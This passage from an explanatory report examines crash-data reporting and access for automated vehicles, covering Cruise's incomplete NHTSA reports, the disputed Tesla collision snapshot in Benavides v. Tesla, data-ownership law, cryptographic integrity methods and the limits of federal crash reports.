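Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to colleagues, including the deputy general counsel, for approval. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. The second report, on 10 October, stated that there were no updates. After General Motors urged Cruise to be more thorough, the third report, on 3 November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

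Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a policy of letting the video "speak for itself", but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. This conclusion deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own.

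Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. Later that year, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

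San Francisco officials obtained the full video within a day, but a family in Florida waited more than five years for theirs. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked Chevrolet when the Tesla hit it, killing her and severely injuring him.

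The car had saved what Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which includes what its cameras detected before the crash. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui use court documents to trace what happened to the snapshot. The car uploaded it to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, and a server sent back a confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Unlinking a file typically removes the reference to it and frees the space, but the contents can survive until the computer overwrites them.

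About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on could start automatic processes, such as a software update, that might overwrite the snapshot.

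Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the highway patrol and enlisted a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected and worked from a forensic copy of its memory. Within minutes, he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

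Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer told jurors, "We didn’t think we had it, and we found out we did." He later called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. However, a Tesla engineer's testimony indicated that someone had probably deliberately deleted the copy in the central database. According to Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, the manager of the Autopilot team thought someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

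Both sides used the recovered data at trial. A video that the hacker made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Chevrolet. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that he would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching.

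At 62 mph, the car would cover 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, it would need about 183 feet to stop, so full braking from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph without preventing the collision. A warning at that moment would have helped much less, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have had only 0.4 seconds left to brake. The snapshot alone does not show whether the car could have warned McGee earlier, for example by using a map, or how far away an attentive driver could have seen the end of the road. The plaintiffs' argument is stronger if an earlier warning was possible, and Tesla's depends on what an attentive driver could have seen.

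In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably affected the verdict significantly. Tesla called that dispute irrelevant in a motion after the trial.

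The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

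### Who may obtain and read the data

American law gives car owners clear rights over EDR data but not over files like Tesla's snapshot. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, EDR data belong to the vehicle's owner, or to the lessee if the vehicle is leased. Others can access the data only with the owner's consent, under a court order, or for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care or traffic safety research that does not disclose personal details. The Act uses the federal definition of an EDR, which excludes audio and video, so it does not give the owner of a crashed car ownership of camera footage on the manufacturer's servers.

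The Act also does little for someone hit by a robotaxi, because the company that operates the robotaxi usually owns it. The injured person can sue and demand the data, but as the Benavides case shows, this works only if the company finds what it holds. Even if the company hands over the file, no one else may be able to read it. Fortune (2018) reported that investigators of the 2018 Mountain View crash depended on Tesla because the car stored its data in a proprietary format.

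The UN rules are meant to prevent both problems for the DSSAD. According to guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, DSSAD data must be readily available through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. A manufacturer could not refuse access on the grounds that the only copy was on its servers. The requirement applies only to DSSAD data, so the much larger ADS log could remain in a private format. National law would still have to determine who may connect to the interface.

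Easier access also creates a privacy problem, because the data can be used against the driver. When NHTSA was revising the timetable for 20-second EDR records, an anonymous commenter warned that misuse of speed, braking and seat belt data could harm vehicle owners, and asked for clear limits on third-party access. NHTSA replied that its rule does not require EDRs to record anything that identifies a person, that EDRs keep data only after a trigger, and that the Driver Privacy Act already restricts access.

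That answer is reasonable for 20 seconds of speed and pedal data, although police can easily link an anonymous record to a driver once they know whose car it came from. It would be weaker for images, because fourteen seconds of video from a city street may show the faces of dozens of people who do not own the car and never agreed to be recorded, and the Act gives them no rights over the video.

Privacy can also conflict with completeness. Some Cruise employees recalled that the chief executive wanted to release only four seconds of video, partly to avoid showing the woman's injuries. There were good reasons to keep such footage from the public, but investigators needed to see it. Cruise could have protected her privacy by giving investigators the full video in confidence and telling reporters that the car had dragged her.

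### What encryption, signatures and ledgers can prove

The IEEE engineers' group wanted NHTSA to require encryption of crash data, warning that people could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the data. Under the proposal, digital keys would limit access to the owner and those with a legal right to the data. NHTSA declined because the idea was outside the scope of its rule.

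Encryption protects privacy well, but it may not stop someone from deleting a file they cannot read. It can also prevent investigators from reading the data if only the manufacturer has the key. The hacker in the Benavides case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

A digital signature is stronger evidence than a hash alone that a file is authentic. The recorder calculates a hash of the file, the short code that investigators use to check their copies, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since the recorder signed it. This check is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the secret key. If the manufacturer has a copy of that key, it could alter the file and sign it again.

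To protect a whole log, the recorder can link its entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the latest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, the hashes of entry 40 and the 60 entries after it no longer match. But if someone cuts off the last ten entries before a crash, which are usually the ones that matter most, the other 90 still form a valid chain.

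A distributed ledger can reveal that entries have been cut from the end of a log, because several independent parties keep copies of the hashes. If an insurer and a regulator both hold the hash of entry 100, the manufacturer cannot plausibly claim that the log ended at 90. The ledger would normally store only the hashes, since a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes and video takes up far more. If the recording disappears, the hash can help prove that it existed but cannot restore it. In the Benavides case, the server's confirmation similarly showed that Tesla had received the snapshot.

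None of these methods can correct an entry that was wrong from the start. If wheel slip makes the recorder store too low a speed, a signature will protect the wrong figure. The Cruise car's log classified a frontal collision as a side impact, and a valid signature would not have corrected that. The methods also cannot reveal an event that the recorder never saved, such as a collision too mild to trigger it.

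Signatures would not have helped much with Cruise's briefings either, because officials watching a shared screen have no file to check. A signed list of every recording from the crash, with the length of each, would have been more useful. If the DMV had received one before the meeting, it would have known to ask for a 45-second video.

### The federal crash reports

Most people who study crashes involving automated vehicles never see a log. They use the reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, in place since 2021. A company must report a qualifying crash if an ADS or a driver assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

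The window determines which crashes a company must report, not how much of each crash it must describe. Some Cruise employees thought the written description could leave out what the car did after the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed because the instructions explicitly ask for post-crash details. Cruise had also concluded that it did not need to file California's collision form, which asks for a description, because it understood the form to apply only to cars with a testing permit. This made the federal report especially important as a written account.

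The public may not see the written description of a crash, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold it as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Cruise disclosed in the written description of its third report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, so redaction could have hidden the dragging while still showing that the car had hit her.

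The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, tested how useful these reports are for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) describes the study, which used reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first had to remove hundreds of redundant records, probably including repeat filings, since Cruise filed three reports on the San Francisco crash. The researchers also removed incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred.

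This cleaning removed about a quarter of the reported crashes, so counting the original reports would overstate the number of crashes by about a third.

The researchers then estimated which of the remaining crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injuries, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the four cities studied. The exact figure depends on these judgements, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse a difference that large.

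The study could not include a similar figure for other companies because the order does not require them to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Ten crashes in a million miles would be a much worse record than ten in 20 million, but the federal reports would look the same. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

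NHTSA eased the order in 2025 by excluding some minor damage, before it proposed the lighter requirements of 2026. The 2025 change brings the reports closer to what human drivers must report to the police. It also makes report counts harder to compare over time, because a company could now file fewer reports than in 2024 even if its cars crashed just as often.
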